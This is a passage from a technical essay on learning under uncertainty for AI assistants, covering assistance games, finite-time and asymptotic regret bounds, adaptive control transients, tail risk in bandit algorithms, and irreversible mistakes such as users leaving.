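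The researchers first tried PPO, a standard learning algorithm, but it failed. Most of the assistant's early actions were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon in control theory, where a controller takes little action when it is highly uncertain. The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses the game's history to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then simulates possible sequences of actions and updates the predictions along the way, so the assistant can take into account what it will learn from watching the person.

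Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next action and acted only when it was confident, much as code-completion tools do. The other received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. Each worked with a simulated person on houses that weren't in the training data:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
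|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study that followed, sixteen people each built the same house four times after a practice round, in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. For helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others like them.

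These results show that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant on a large problem, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from uncertainty, because the other assistants also differed in their training methods and data. A cleaner test would keep the same network and search but make the assistant treat the most likely house as the real one. The study also had no full RLHF baseline, because the usual RLHF methods don't fit a two-player game.

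Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight versions of a simulated person, and the choice of version greatly affected how good the assistants were. Two versions built houses almost as efficiently as possible, but they predicted real people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from versions that combined imitation of real players with planning. This supports the concern about wrong models of the person. In this case, the harmful assumption was that people are close to rational.

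Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a task in mind and another judging whether the assistant completed it. Both the user's behaviour and the score would then come from models that could be wrong about people, whereas in Minecraft the plan determines whether a block is correct.

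## Do proofs of long-run optimality limit the early losses?

A theorem about what happens as the number of decisions goes to infinity doesn't limit how much a policy loses in its first hundred decisions, or even its first million. Only a bound with stated constants can do that, and many such bounds are too loose to help someone who will use an assistant a few hundred times. In some problems, no reasonable policy can avoid early losses.

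### Five kinds of guarantee

The table lists the main guarantees from weak to strong. R(T) is the expected regret after T rounds. The last column applies to a user who likes one option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5, when the assistant knows neither probability. Always picking the worse option would give an expected regret of 300 after 1,000 rounds.

| Guarantee | What it promises | Limit on regret over the first 1,000 rounds |
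|---|---|---|
| Consistent estimates | The estimates converge to the truth | None |
| Optimal long-run average | R(T)/T goes to zero | None |
| Logarithmic regret with the Lai–Robbins constant | R(T)/ln T goes to the smallest value possible | None |
| Finite-time bound | R(T) is below a stated number that depends on the truth | About 185 |
| Uniform bound | R(T) is below one stated number for every possible truth | About 236 |

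The order at the top of the table is not strict, because consistent estimates and optimal actions can each occur without the other. A policy that picks at random one time in ten forever can have consistent estimates while its total loss grows in proportion to T. A linear controller that always overestimates two parameters by the same factor can still act optimally.

### Ten thousand bad choices

A simple construction shows why the first three guarantees don't limit early losses. Take any policy that has all three. Build a new policy that picks option B 10,000 times, discards the results and then starts the original policy from scratch. If B is the worse option by 0.3, the new policy loses 3,000 before it begins to learn. If B is the better option, those rounds lose nothing. In both cases the prefix adds a fixed amount to regret, which leaves the limits unchanged:

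- The new policy's estimates are those of the original policy with a delay, so they still converge to the truth.
- Its average regret is at most (3,000 + R(T − 10,000))/T, which still goes to zero.
- Its regret divided by ln T is at most (3,000 + R(T − 10,000))/ln T, which still goes to the Lai–Robbins constant.

The same argument works for a prefix of a million rounds, which could lose 300,000. In the example, the Lai–Robbins constant is about 1.34, so the logarithmic term wouldn't reach the 3,000 until T was about 10⁹⁶⁹.

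Even a proof that total regret stays bounded doesn't limit the early losses if the bound is an unspecified constant, because total regret would still be bounded if it were 3,000 higher. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games, Part I*, Shimkin and Shwartz (1994) rank policies by how fast their losses grow, with bounded loss as the best possible result. They study a player who doesn't know the payoffs of a repeated game and faces an opponent who does. Acting on the maximum-likelihood estimate can lose in proportion to time, while a version of cost-biased estimation loses at most in proportion to the logarithm of time. They note that the growth rate is a practical measure when the horizon is very long and the player doesn't know its exact length.

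Their method also shows how a better rate can come with a worse constant. In round t, the player keeps every candidate whose likelihood is within a factor t^(1+ε) of the best-fitting one, then acts on the candidate that predicts the highest payoff. The long-run bound is proportional to (1 + ε) ln T, so a smaller ε lowers it. But the proof also needs a bound on how often the player wrongly drops the true candidate. For each rival candidate, that bound is the sum of 1/t^(1+ε) over all rounds, which is about 1.6 when ε = 1 and about 101 when ε = 0.01. The smaller ε almost halves the long-run bound but raises this constant, which the logarithmic rate omits, sixtyfold.

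### Where the Lai–Robbins constant comes from

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any policy that learns reliably has to keep trying inferior options, and they found the lowest rate at which it can do so. For options that the user either likes or dislikes, the rate depends on

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the average evidence that one response gives against a liking probability of q when the true probability is p. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, it is about 0.223.

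Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short proof. Call the better option A and the worse one B. Now imagine a twin problem in which A is unchanged but the user likes B with a probability just above 0.8. A policy that learns reliably has to pick B rarely in the original problem and almost always in the twin. The two problems differ only in the responses to B, so the policy has to get the evidence that separates them by picking B. Garivier and colleagues express this as an inequality:

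(expected picks of B) × kl(0.5, 0.8) ≥ kl(share of picks that go to B in the original, share in the twin)

The inequality holds in the limit as the twin's B approaches 0.8. "Reliably" means that in every problem the number of inferior picks grows more slowly than any positive power of T. The right-hand side then grows like ln T, so the policy has to pick B about ln T/0.223 times, losing 0.3 each time. At T = 1,000, this expression gives 31 picks and a regret of 9.3.

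The result is a lower limit on regret only as T goes to infinity, and it can be far too high before then. At T = 10 the expression gives 3.1, although regret over ten rounds can't exceed 3. If the liking probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49, it exceeds the regret from always picking the worse option until about round 54,500. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on six options with liking probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, and its average regret stayed well below the supposed lower bound at every horizon they could run.

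They also prove a version for finite T, which subtracts a term of order ln ln T from the number of picks. Because of this correction, the theorem as stated only becomes informative when T is larger than K·C·(ln T)⁹, where K is the number of options and C is a constant that depends on the policy. With two options and C = 1, this happens at around 70 trillion rounds.

### Two answers for the same thousand rounds

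UCB1 is the upper-confidence-bound rule described earlier, with a margin of √(2 ln t / n) after n tries of an option. Auer and others proved in 2002 that with two options a gap Δ apart, its expected regret after T rounds is at most

8 ln T/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

With Δ = 0.3 and T = 1,000, the bound is 184.2 + 1.3, or about 185. It holds from the first round, but until about round 570 it is higher than 0.3T, the loss from always picking the worse option, so it doesn't rule out any possible loss before then.

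The bound of 185 is about 20 times the Lai–Robbins figure of 9.3 because it allows for many picks of B. Unless one of the averages is unusually far from its true value, B's average is at most 0.5 plus its margin, so B's score is at most 0.5 plus twice its margin, while A's score is at least 0.8. UCB1 can therefore pick B only while twice B's margin is at least 0.3, which holds until n reaches 8 ln T/0.09, or 614 picks.

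Three things make 614 so much larger than 31:

- The proof allows B's average to be too high by a full margin throughout, which doubles the distance that the margin has to cover and multiplies the number of picks by four.
- UCB1's margin is twice as wide as it needs to be for the best long-run rate, which multiplies the number by another four.
- The bound uses only the gap, replacing kl(0.5, 0.8) = 0.223 with the cruder value 2Δ² = 0.18, which accounts for a factor of 1.24.

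They multiply to about 19.8. Only the margin's extra width affects what UCB1 does; the rest is slack in the proof. If both averages equalled their true values throughout, UCB1 would keep the two scores level by picking B about 77 times in 1,000 rounds, for a loss of about 23. That calculation ignores noise, but it suggests the guaranteed figure is several times too high. Neither formula is a good forecast for an actual user, because the 9.3 isn't a guarantee at this horizon and the 185 mostly reflects how the proof works.

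The assistant also can't calculate the finite-time bound without knowing Δ, and the bound is very loose when Δ is small. With a gap of 0.01, the formula gives about 5,500 for the first 1,000 rounds, although the assistant can't lose more than 10 in that time. A uniform bound avoids the need to know Δ. For each gap, regret is at most the smaller of ΔT and the formula above. At T = 1,000, this smaller value is largest when the two are equal, which happens when Δ is about 0.24 and both are about 236. So UCB1 loses at most 236 on average in its first 1,000 rounds, whatever the two options are worth. This method gives no useful limit for the first 32 rounds.

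This uniform bound grows in proportion to √(T ln T), faster than log T, because the hardest gap shrinks as T grows. Garivier and colleagues restate the corresponding lower bound. For any policy, some problem with K options has a regret of at least √(KT)/20, provided T is at least K. For two options and 1,000 rounds, that is only 2.2, so the best worst-case guarantee at this horizon lies between 2.2 and 236.

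Many guarantees for learning from preferences are harder to use than UCB1's because their constants are unstated, as in the decoy theorem, or enormous, like the factor exp(η) for greedy training. The constant in Vignola and colleagues' log² T theorem for linear control depends on the unknown system. All of these bounds also apply only to average regret and don't limit how much losses vary between runs.

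### The early phase no policy can skip

No proof can guarantee low regret from the first round, because early responses don't provide enough information to tell similar options apart. Garivier and colleagues show that regret grows almost in proportion to time during this early period. Their theorem covers any policy that, whatever the options are worth, picks the best one at least as often on average as random choice would. This condition excludes policies such as "always pick A", which have no regret if A is best but keep losing in every round if it isn't.

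Suppose the two options have liking probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49. In a twin problem, the second option is slightly better than 0.50, so the policy has to pick it at least half the time. Until the responses can distinguish 0.49 from 0.50, the policy behaves almost the same way in the original problem. In general, with K options, it picks an inferior one at least

(T/K) × (1 − √(2T × kl))

times on average, where kl compares the inferior option with the best. This is at least half of what random choice would give as long as T is no more than 1/(8 × kl).

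For 0.50 and 0.49, that phase lasts 625 rounds, with at least 156 expected picks of the worse option. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. During this phase, the number of worse picks stayed between the theorem's minimum and the number expected from random choice, and the phase seemed to last longer than the theorem guarantees. For options near 0.5, halving the gap makes the guaranteed phase four times as long. Each mistake then loses half as much, so the loss within the phase doubles.

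The initial phase also gets longer with more options. For seven options with liking probabilities from 0.043 to 0.05, another theorem by Garivier and colleagues implies that at least 43 per cent of the first 1,600 or so picks go to inferior options. The theorem applies to policies that treat identical best options alike and pick the best options at least as often when the others get worse. Differences between the options become visible in a transition after this phase, and regret grows logarithmically only after that transition. Garivier and colleagues warn that applications may never reach the logarithmic phase, especially when there are many options.

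The almost linear phase matters less when the options are far apart. For 0.8 and 0.5, the formula 1/(8 × kl) gives less than one round. The phase also doesn't constrain an assistant that starts with good information about its user, because it needn't start by treating the options alike. If a thousand similar users preferred A, starting with A will usually reduce the early losses, though it will increase them for a user who prefers B.

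### Start-up costs in control

Early losses can be far larger when mistakes affect the situations that follow. In *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Hazan (2020) study a controller that doesn't know how its linear system works or how to keep it stable, and can't restart it. They prove that for every controller there is a system on which regret is at least 2^Ω(L), which is exponential in L. L measures the system's size by adding its dimensions to several other quantities, such as how strongly the system can amplify a state. Randomising doesn't avoid this loss, and the result holds even without noise.

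The construction makes the state grow exponentially before the controller has enough information to stop it. Suppose, for example, that the state has ten parts and the controller learns how the system responds in only one new direction at each step. If the deviation doubles at each step, it grows from 1 to 1,024 by the time the controller has learned all ten directions, and the squared loss is then about a million. With twenty parts, the squared loss would be about a trillion.

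Chen and Hazan's own algorithm begins by applying large controls to identify the system, then computes a controller that will stabilise it, and only then concentrates on keeping regret low. For quadratic losses, its regret is at most about

2^O(L log L) + poly(L) × √T

where poly(L) is a polynomial in L that also involves the stability of the controller found. A summary of this result as "√T regret" would leave out the first term. If the start-up cost were a million and the factor in front of √T were 1, the second term would take a trillion rounds to reach the same size.

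The √T results for certainty-equivalent control avoid the start-up term because they assume a controller that already stabilises the system. The exponential early loss is also a worst case over systems, so a particular system may be much easier. For an assistant, the result applies most directly to tasks where errors compound, such as managing a user's debts. An assistant that chooses the length of each reply loses at most a fixed amount per mistake, and a bad first choice doesn't make the next one harder.

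### Bounds on the transient

Control engineers call the period before a system settles its transient. Some of their proofs cover the transient with explicit constants. A standard example has a position q that moves at the rate aq + u, where u is the control and a is an unknown number. The controller wants to hold q at zero. It uses

u = −(â + k)q

where â is its estimate of a and k is a positive safety margin, and it raises â at the rate γq². To analyse this, engineers combine the deviation and the estimation error in one quantity:

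V = q²/2 + (a − â)²/(2γ)

In the time derivative of V, the terms containing the unknown error cancel, and V falls at the rate kq². V therefore never exceeds its starting value V₀, which limits how far q can stray at any moment. The total squared deviation over all time is at most V₀/k. If the designer knows how wrong the first estimate could be, this bound is uniform and holds from the first instant.

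Suppose q starts at 1, a is 3, the first estimate is 0 and k is 1. The equations for this case have an exact solution, which gives the following results:

| Adaptation rate γ | Bound on total squared deviation | Actual total | Largest deviation | Final estimate of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.24 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 12.2 |

In both cases the estimate rises past the true value of 3 and never returns, so this controller fails the weakest guarantee in the earlier table. But its deviations are small from the start and shrink to zero. Faster adaptation reduces them further but leaves the estimate four times too high, so the controller would overreact to any later disturbance. The bound doesn't include the effort of pushing, and the simple proof assumes no noise.

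Chen and Hazan's lower bound also holds without noise, but in their setting the controller acts only once per step and there may be many unknown directions. Here the controller can react at every instant, the effect of its push is known, and only one number is unknown.

### Optimising for a fixed horizon

Another way to control early losses is to choose a deadline and minimise the policy's losses before then. Fefferman, Guillén Pegueroles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal control with learning on the fly*, do this for a simple moving particle, and Gurevich, Goswami and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Control with Learning on the Fly*, do it for a system with an unknown constant drift. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, add random noise to the system in the last example and count both the squared position and the squared control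 as losses up to a time T. Their motivating example is a pilot who must land an aircraft that has just lost a wing, and so can't wait for good long-run behaviour.

If a has a known prior, the best strategy is the exact hedging policy. The history matters only through two totals, ζ₁ and ζ₂. The least-squares estimate of a is ζ₁/ζ₂, and ζ₂, the accumulated squared position, measures how much information the controller has about a. The best control depends on these totals, the current position and the time, so it can adjust to how much information the controller has and how much time remains to use more. Holding the particle close to zero slows learning because ζ₂ then grows slowly.

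Carruth and colleagues also solve a version without a prior, in which the controller knows only that a lies in some interval and tries to minimise its worst-case regret over that interval. Regret compares the controller's cost with the cost when a is known, and can be the difference between them, their ratio, or a mixture of the two. They show that the best strategy is a Bayesian one for a particular prior. That prior puts all its weight on finitely many values of a, which are exactly the values at which the strategy's regret is highest.

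A strategy with these properties must have the lowest possible worst-case regret. If another strategy had a lower one, it would have a lower cost at every value in the prior, and so a lower average cost under that prior. This is impossible, because the first strategy already has the lowest possible average cost. Carruth and colleagues prove the harder part, that such a prior and strategy exist.

The running example illustrates this result on a small scale. A is known to be worth 0.5, B is worth either 0.8 or 0.2, and two rounds remain. Picking A twice loses 0.6 if B is good and nothing if B is bad. Trying B first, and staying with it only after a "like", loses an average of 0.06 if B is good and 0.36 if B is bad. An assistant that tries B with probability two-thirds, and otherwise picks A twice, has an expected regret of 0.24 in both cases. No policy can guarantee less. The prior behind this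 guarantee gives B a 0.4 chance of being good, because at that probability the two plans have the same expected value.

We couldn't use an asymptotic theorem to choose between these plans, because two rounds never affect a limit. The finite-horizon approach gives the lowest achievable worst-case loss at the chosen deadline, with no unspecified constant. But so far it works only for very simple systems. Carruth and colleagues' theorems cover systems with one position and one unknown number, a. The theorems assume that the equation for the best cost has a well-behaved solution, which the team's simulations support but which they haven't proved. If a can be any real number, they can get within any chosen percentage of the lowest worst-case regret. When the effect of the control is also unknown, *A Bounded Regret Strategy for Linear Dynamics with Unknown Control* (2023) gives a strategy that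 has bounded regret but isn't optimal.

### When the best policy never learns

Long-run optimality isn't necessary for good performance either. Someone who cares more about the near future may do best with a policy under which they sometimes never learn the truth. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, prove that under general conditions a decision maker's beliefs converge, though not always to the true value. The best policy leads to complete learning in only some of their cases.

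The running example shows how this depends on patience. With a discount factor δ, a payoff t rounds from now counts δᵗ times as much as one now. The assistant starts with a 0.4 probability that B is good, and solving the exact planning problem gives these policies:

| Discount factor | When the assistant gives up on B | Chance of giving up on a good B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Before trying it | 100% |
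| 0.9 | When dislikes outnumber likes by 1 | 25% |
| 0.99 | When dislikes outnumber likes by 3 | 1.6% |

Each policy is the best available at its discount factor, but it has a positive probability of settling on A for a user who would prefer B, so its expected undiscounted regret grows in proportion to time. At any discount factor below about 0.48, the assistant never tries B.

Michael Rothschild brought this problem into economics in 1974, with a shop that experiments with two prices like a gambler choosing between slot machines. He showed that even a shop that experiments optimally can settle on the wrong price. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) describe McLennan's 1984 example, in which the seller can choose any price. There are two possible demand curves and, as with Wieland's two lines, the seller learns nothing about which is correct by charging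 the price where they cross. For one belief about which curve is correct, that price also maximises expected revenue.

Suppose this happens when the seller gives the second curve a probability of 0.5, and the seller's initial probability is 0.3. For some demand curves, no single sale or refusal can move the belief past 0.5, because prices close to the crossing point provide very little information. The belief then ends at either 0 or 0.5. Since a Bayesian's expected future belief equals the current one, it ends at 0.5 with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the second curve is the true one, the seller is certain to end there and never learns the truth. If the first curve is true, the probability of ending there is about 0.43. McLennan proved that this can happen even when the seller values future revenue and experiments optimally.

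Loertscher and McLennan extend the result to any finite number of possible demand curves, without requiring a barrier that beliefs can't cross. Near the uninformative action, each observation multiplies the belief's distance from the trap by some factor. If the average logarithm of that factor is negative in every direction, the belief has a positive probability of converging to the trap. Their proof starts with a decision maker who ignores the future, then shows that the best policy changes only slightly when the future has a small weight.

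When actions can vary continuously, the trap depends on impatience. A small change in price reduces expected revenue in proportion to the square of the change, and the value of the information it provides also grows with the square, so which is larger depends on the weight given to the future. Loertscher and McLennan note that when the discount factor is close to 1, it's generally a mistake to choose an action close to the uninformative one. With separate options such as A and B, an experiment can't be made arbitrarily small, so incomplete learning can remain optimal at any discount factor below 1.

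A discounting assistant could still have a long-run guarantee at almost no loss. It could follow its best discounted policy for 200 rounds, then switch to one that achieves the Lai–Robbins constant. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the rounds after the switch together count for less than a hundred-millionth of one round today. The switch would replace linear regret with the best possible logarithmic rate, but the user's first 200 rounds would be the same.

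## What if an early mistake is very large or cannot be undone?

Expected regret averages over all the ways the feedback could turn out, so a small value doesn't rule out very large losses in rare runs. An average loss of 12 could mean that every user loses 12, or that one user in a thousand loses 12,000 and the rest lose nothing. Most proofs about regret also assume that a policy can make up for a mistake by choosing better later. That assumption fails if a user leaves permanently, or if an assistant deletes something the user can't replace.

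### How policies tuned for the average fail

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study policies that achieve the Lai–Robbins constant, the lowest possible long-run rate of expected regret. Thompson sampling is one such policy, and KL-UCB, a refined upper-confidence-bound rule, is another. For many kinds of continuous ratings, including normally distributed ones, the regret R(T) of every such policy satisfies

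P(R(T) > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ compares only the powers of x and ignores slower-changing factors. A loss ten times as large is therefore only about ten times less likely, whereas under a bell curve it would be vastly less likely. The Cauchy distribution has a tail of this shape, and Fan and Glynn call this one truncated because regret can't exceed the loss from choosing badly in every round.

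The cause is early bad luck with the better option. Suppose two options are worth 0.8 and 0.5, and the ratings have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If an option's ratings average m, with m below 0.5, a tuned policy picks it only about 2 ln T/(0.5 − m)² times in T rounds. If the better option's ratings happen to average m over those few picks, the policy spends nearly all its time on the worse one. The probability of that is about

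T^(−(0.8 − m)²/(0.5 − m)²)

In a million rounds, a dozen ratings that average −1 would be enough, with a probability of about T^(−1.44). Four or five ratings that average −2 would also be enough, and this is more likely, with a probability of about T^(−1.25). As the average falls further, the exponent approaches −1.

The opposite mistake, overrating the worse option, is far rarer. The policy would keep collecting new ratings of that option, so to go on overrating it, the policy would need unusually high ratings in a number of rounds proportional to T. The probability of such a streak falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with very large regret, the ratings of the worse option look typical.

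Most runs go well. By a formula from Fan and Glynn's earlier work, regret in the example is typically about 92 after a million rounds. The standard deviation among ordinary runs is about 35, which is a variance of about 1,200. But if the factor in front of 1/x were 1, the one run in 100,000 that loses 100,000 would add about 100,000 to the variance. Fan and Glynn show that average squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T, although average regret grows only like ln T. A policy tuned for the average therefore gives little protection to someone who minds large losses more than small ones.

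Likes and dislikes produce a thinner tail, since a rating can't be worse than a dislike. For liking probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the exponent is −ln(0.2)/ln(0.5), or about −2.3. The advantage almost disappears when the options are close together. For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, the exponent is about −1.03.

Those exponents assume that the designer knows the form of the ratings. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, drop that assumption for a generalised version of KL-UCB, which requires only, for example, that the ratings lie within certain limits or that large values are not too frequent. They prove that the policy still achieves the best long-run average and that the tail exponent for the second-best option is −1 or lower. This bound adds little for losses that grow like a power of T, because any policy with logarithmic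 average regret satisfies it there. It is more informative about smaller losses and about the third-best option and below. Their strongest result is the exact exponent for ratings that can take only finitely many known values, such as one to five stars. For other ratings within fixed limits, a gap remains between the known upper and lower bounds.

### A wrong model of the noise

A tuned policy explores just enough for the noise level it was tuned for. If the ratings are noisier than that, unlucky streaks are more common. Suppose KL-UCB is tuned for a variance of σ² but the true variance is σ₀². Fan and Glynn show that the tail exponent of regret becomes −σ²/σ₀², and if σ₀² is larger than σ², expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²).

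Any underestimate of the variance therefore invalidates the logarithmic guarantee, but a small one may not matter in practice. If the true variance is 10 per cent higher than expected, the new rate is T^0.09, which, ignoring constants, doesn't overtake ln T until about 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds. If the true variance is 50 per cent higher, the rate is T^(1/3), which overtakes ln T after about 93 rounds.

A user's moods can have the same effect as extra noise. Fan and Glynn consider a user who likes the best option 80 per cent of the time and the second-best 70 per cent of the time. If responses are independent, the tail exponent is −1.34. Now suppose the user likes the best option 87.5 per cent of the time after a like, but only 50 per cent of the time after a dislike. The overall rate is still 80 per cent, but dislikes come in clusters and the exponent rises to −0.58. The expected number of inferior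 picks then grows at least about as fast as T^0.42.

In their model, a user's mood about an option stays fixed while the policy isn't picking it, so a user who disliked a joke in March is in the same mood about jokes in June. Real moods usually pass, so returning to the option should work better than the model implies. The danger is greater for an assistant that collects all its early evidence about an option in one afternoon when the user is in a bad mood.

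### What extra exploration buys

The remedy is to explore more than minimizing average regret requires. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB so that it explores an inferior option 1 + b times as much, which lowers the tail exponent to −(1 + b) or less. With b = 1, typical regret in the example with normal noise would double from about 92 to 184 after a million rounds, while the chance of losing more than x would fall from about 1/x to about 1/x². Fan and Glynn prove that no policy can have the thinner tail in every problem of a given class without this increase in long-run average regret. The modified policy's regret also still grows logarithmically if the true variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed variance.

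This makes UCB1's wide margin look better. For likes and dislikes, the extra picks it causes bring the tail exponent to −4 or lower, by Fan and Glynn's result. For ratings with normal noise and a variance of 1, the same margin is no wider than needed, and the exponent is again −1.

In simulations of up to about 10,000 rounds, the tail exponents were close to the predicted ones. But an exponent alone doesn't bound the chance of losing a given amount, because the omitted factors could be large. The remedy also works only if another try can correct a bad first impression, so the option must still be available and the user must still be there.

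### Why proofs about regret assume recovery

In a bandit problem, every round offers the same options, so trying each a few times does limited harm. When actions have lasting effects, researchers usually assume either that the task restarts at intervals or that the decision maker can reach every situation from every other one. The second assumption is called ergodicity.

Without such an assumption, low regret can be impossible. Suppose one of two buttons opens a user's archive and the other erases it, and the only way to learn which is which is to press one. Access to the archive is worth 1 a round for T rounds. A policy that presses the left button first with probability p, and otherwise the right, loses about pT on average if the left button erases the archive, and about (1 − p)T if the right button does. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, and pressing neither button loses T.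 Every policy's worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

Some long-run guarantees avoid this difficulty by changing the benchmark. Regret compares a policy with the best possible from the start, whereas asymptotic optimality, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) define it in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compares it with the best still possible from the present situation. After an assistant has erased the archive, all policies do equally well, so the assistant counts as optimal.

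### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that even this weaker goal is dangerous. They consider any agent that chooses actions, receives rewards between 0 and 1, and can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of what happens next. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best value still available, with probability 1.

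*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs such an agent, which explores more when it expects to learn more. The result requires that the agent not become ever more farsighted. Its probability of exploring approaches zero, but it never completely stops exploring.

The 2020 theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, such as the destruction of the agent or the loss of a user's archive, with probability 1 either the event eventually happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it. Losing the ability means that the agent does not keep returning forever to recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action, lasting a set number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

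In the proof, an agent tries a risky action only n times. Another computable environment matches the true one until the action's next use, after which every reward is maximal. The agent can't tell the two environments apart from its experience. In the second, it would pass up nearly maximal reward forever, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try the action again, and because this holds for every n, it must do so infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it through 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and through infinitely many it is zero.

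The theorem covers any asymptotically optimal agent of this kind, but it doesn't show when the event will happen. If an agent took the 1 per cent risk with probability 1/t in round t, the chance that the event had happened would reach one half at around round 10³⁰, so the early rounds could be quite safe.

It also depends on the agent considering every computable environment, including those in which the thousandth deletion of an archive brings permanently high reward. An assistant that considers only plausible users has no such reason to keep deleting archives. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that sensibly stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky one gives nothing at first and may start to give 1 at some unknown time, or never. With a discount factor of 0.9, one attempt at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875.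 But if an attempt in round 100 fails, the chance that the risky action will ever give a reward is below 1 per cent, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. Since this is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, the agent stops exploring and gives up its chance of being asymptotically optimal in every environment.

### Customers who leave

Systems that learn preferences commonly face one irreversible loss, which is users leaving. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Learning of Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, report evidence of this from an airline's series of advertising campaigns. They model recommendation as a linear bandit problem in which a customer's unknown tastes determine how relevant each product is, and the customer uses that relevance to decide whether to stay. A poor recommendation can therefore end both sales to that customer and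 the system's chance to learn their tastes.

In the running example, suppose the user tolerates anything worth at least 0.5 but leaves permanently with probability ℓ each time the assistant picks a B worth 0.2. Every round after the user leaves is worth nothing.

Having more rounds left no longer guarantees that a trial is worthwhile. Even if one trial revealed B's value completely, the expected gain would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 per later round, and the expected loss from departures would be 0.6 × ℓ × 0.5 = 0.3ℓ per later round. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of rounds left, so if ℓ is 40 per cent or more, the assistant should never try B, however long it expects to serve the user.

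At lower values of ℓ, a trial can still pay, but the amount of testing matters. The table shows the expected totals over a hundred rounds when ℓ is 10 per cent:

| Policy | If B is good | If B is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick A | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Try B nine times, then commit | 79.5 | 18.5 | 42.9 |
| Drop B once dislikes outnumber likes | 72.6 | 42.2 | 54.4 |
| Ask first and get a perfect answer | 80.0 | 50.0 | 62.0 |

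When users never left, the best schedule was nine trials, worth about 59.8. When users can leave, nine trials are worse than none, because 61 per cent of the users for whom B is bad leave during the experiment. Dropping B at the first sign that it is bad loses only 15 per cent of those users, but it also drops B for a quarter of the users for whom it is good.

A later version, *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, draws a similar conclusion and warns platforms against exploring too much when customers readily leave. It proposes restricting the available products before learning begins, using an integer program (an optimisation over whole-number choices). A bandit method then learns within the restricted set. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues prove that this keeps a significant fraction of customers engaged, and the method significantly improved engagement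 in experiments on movie-recommendation data.

Restricting the products before learning is the reverse of Fan and Glynn's remedy, which is to explore more. More exploration reduces the chance of a disastrous run when the assistant can always return to an option, but raises it when a bad trial drives the user away. Both remedies are forms of hedging, so knowing that the estimates are uncertain isn't enough to choose between them. The choice also depends on whether a mistake would be reversible.

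### Limiting what an experiment can lose

A conservative bandit policy limits experimentation so that, at every round, its total reward is at least 1 − α times what always choosing a known safe option would have earned. Suppose A is the safe option and α is 0.1. Each round then adds 0.05 to how far the assistant's total may fall below A's, while a trial of B can earn up to 0.3 less than A. The assistant can first try B in round 6 and, if the results stay discouraging, again about once every six rounds.

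This guarantee applies from the first decision. Its drawback is delay, since a user who would prefer B loses 0.3 in each of the first five rounds. The algorithm by Vignola and colleagues has a related safeguard, but it falls back on a known stabilising controller only after its checks detect a problem.

The allowance is much less useful if a trial can end the relationship. Always choosing A earns 50 over a hundred rounds, so the assistant has to secure at least 45 even if B is bad and the user leaves immediately. It therefore can't try B until round 91, which leaves only nine rounds to use the result. A conservative policy that ignored the chance of the user leaving would still start testing in round 6, so it couldn't guarantee the 45.

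A stricter approach is to act on the worst plausible estimate, as Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy does. In the running example, the assistant scores B at 0.2 and always picks A. No user does worse than they would with A, as long as the plausible range contains the truth and A is safe. But because the assistant never tries B, it never narrows the range, and the average loss over a hundred rounds is again 12.

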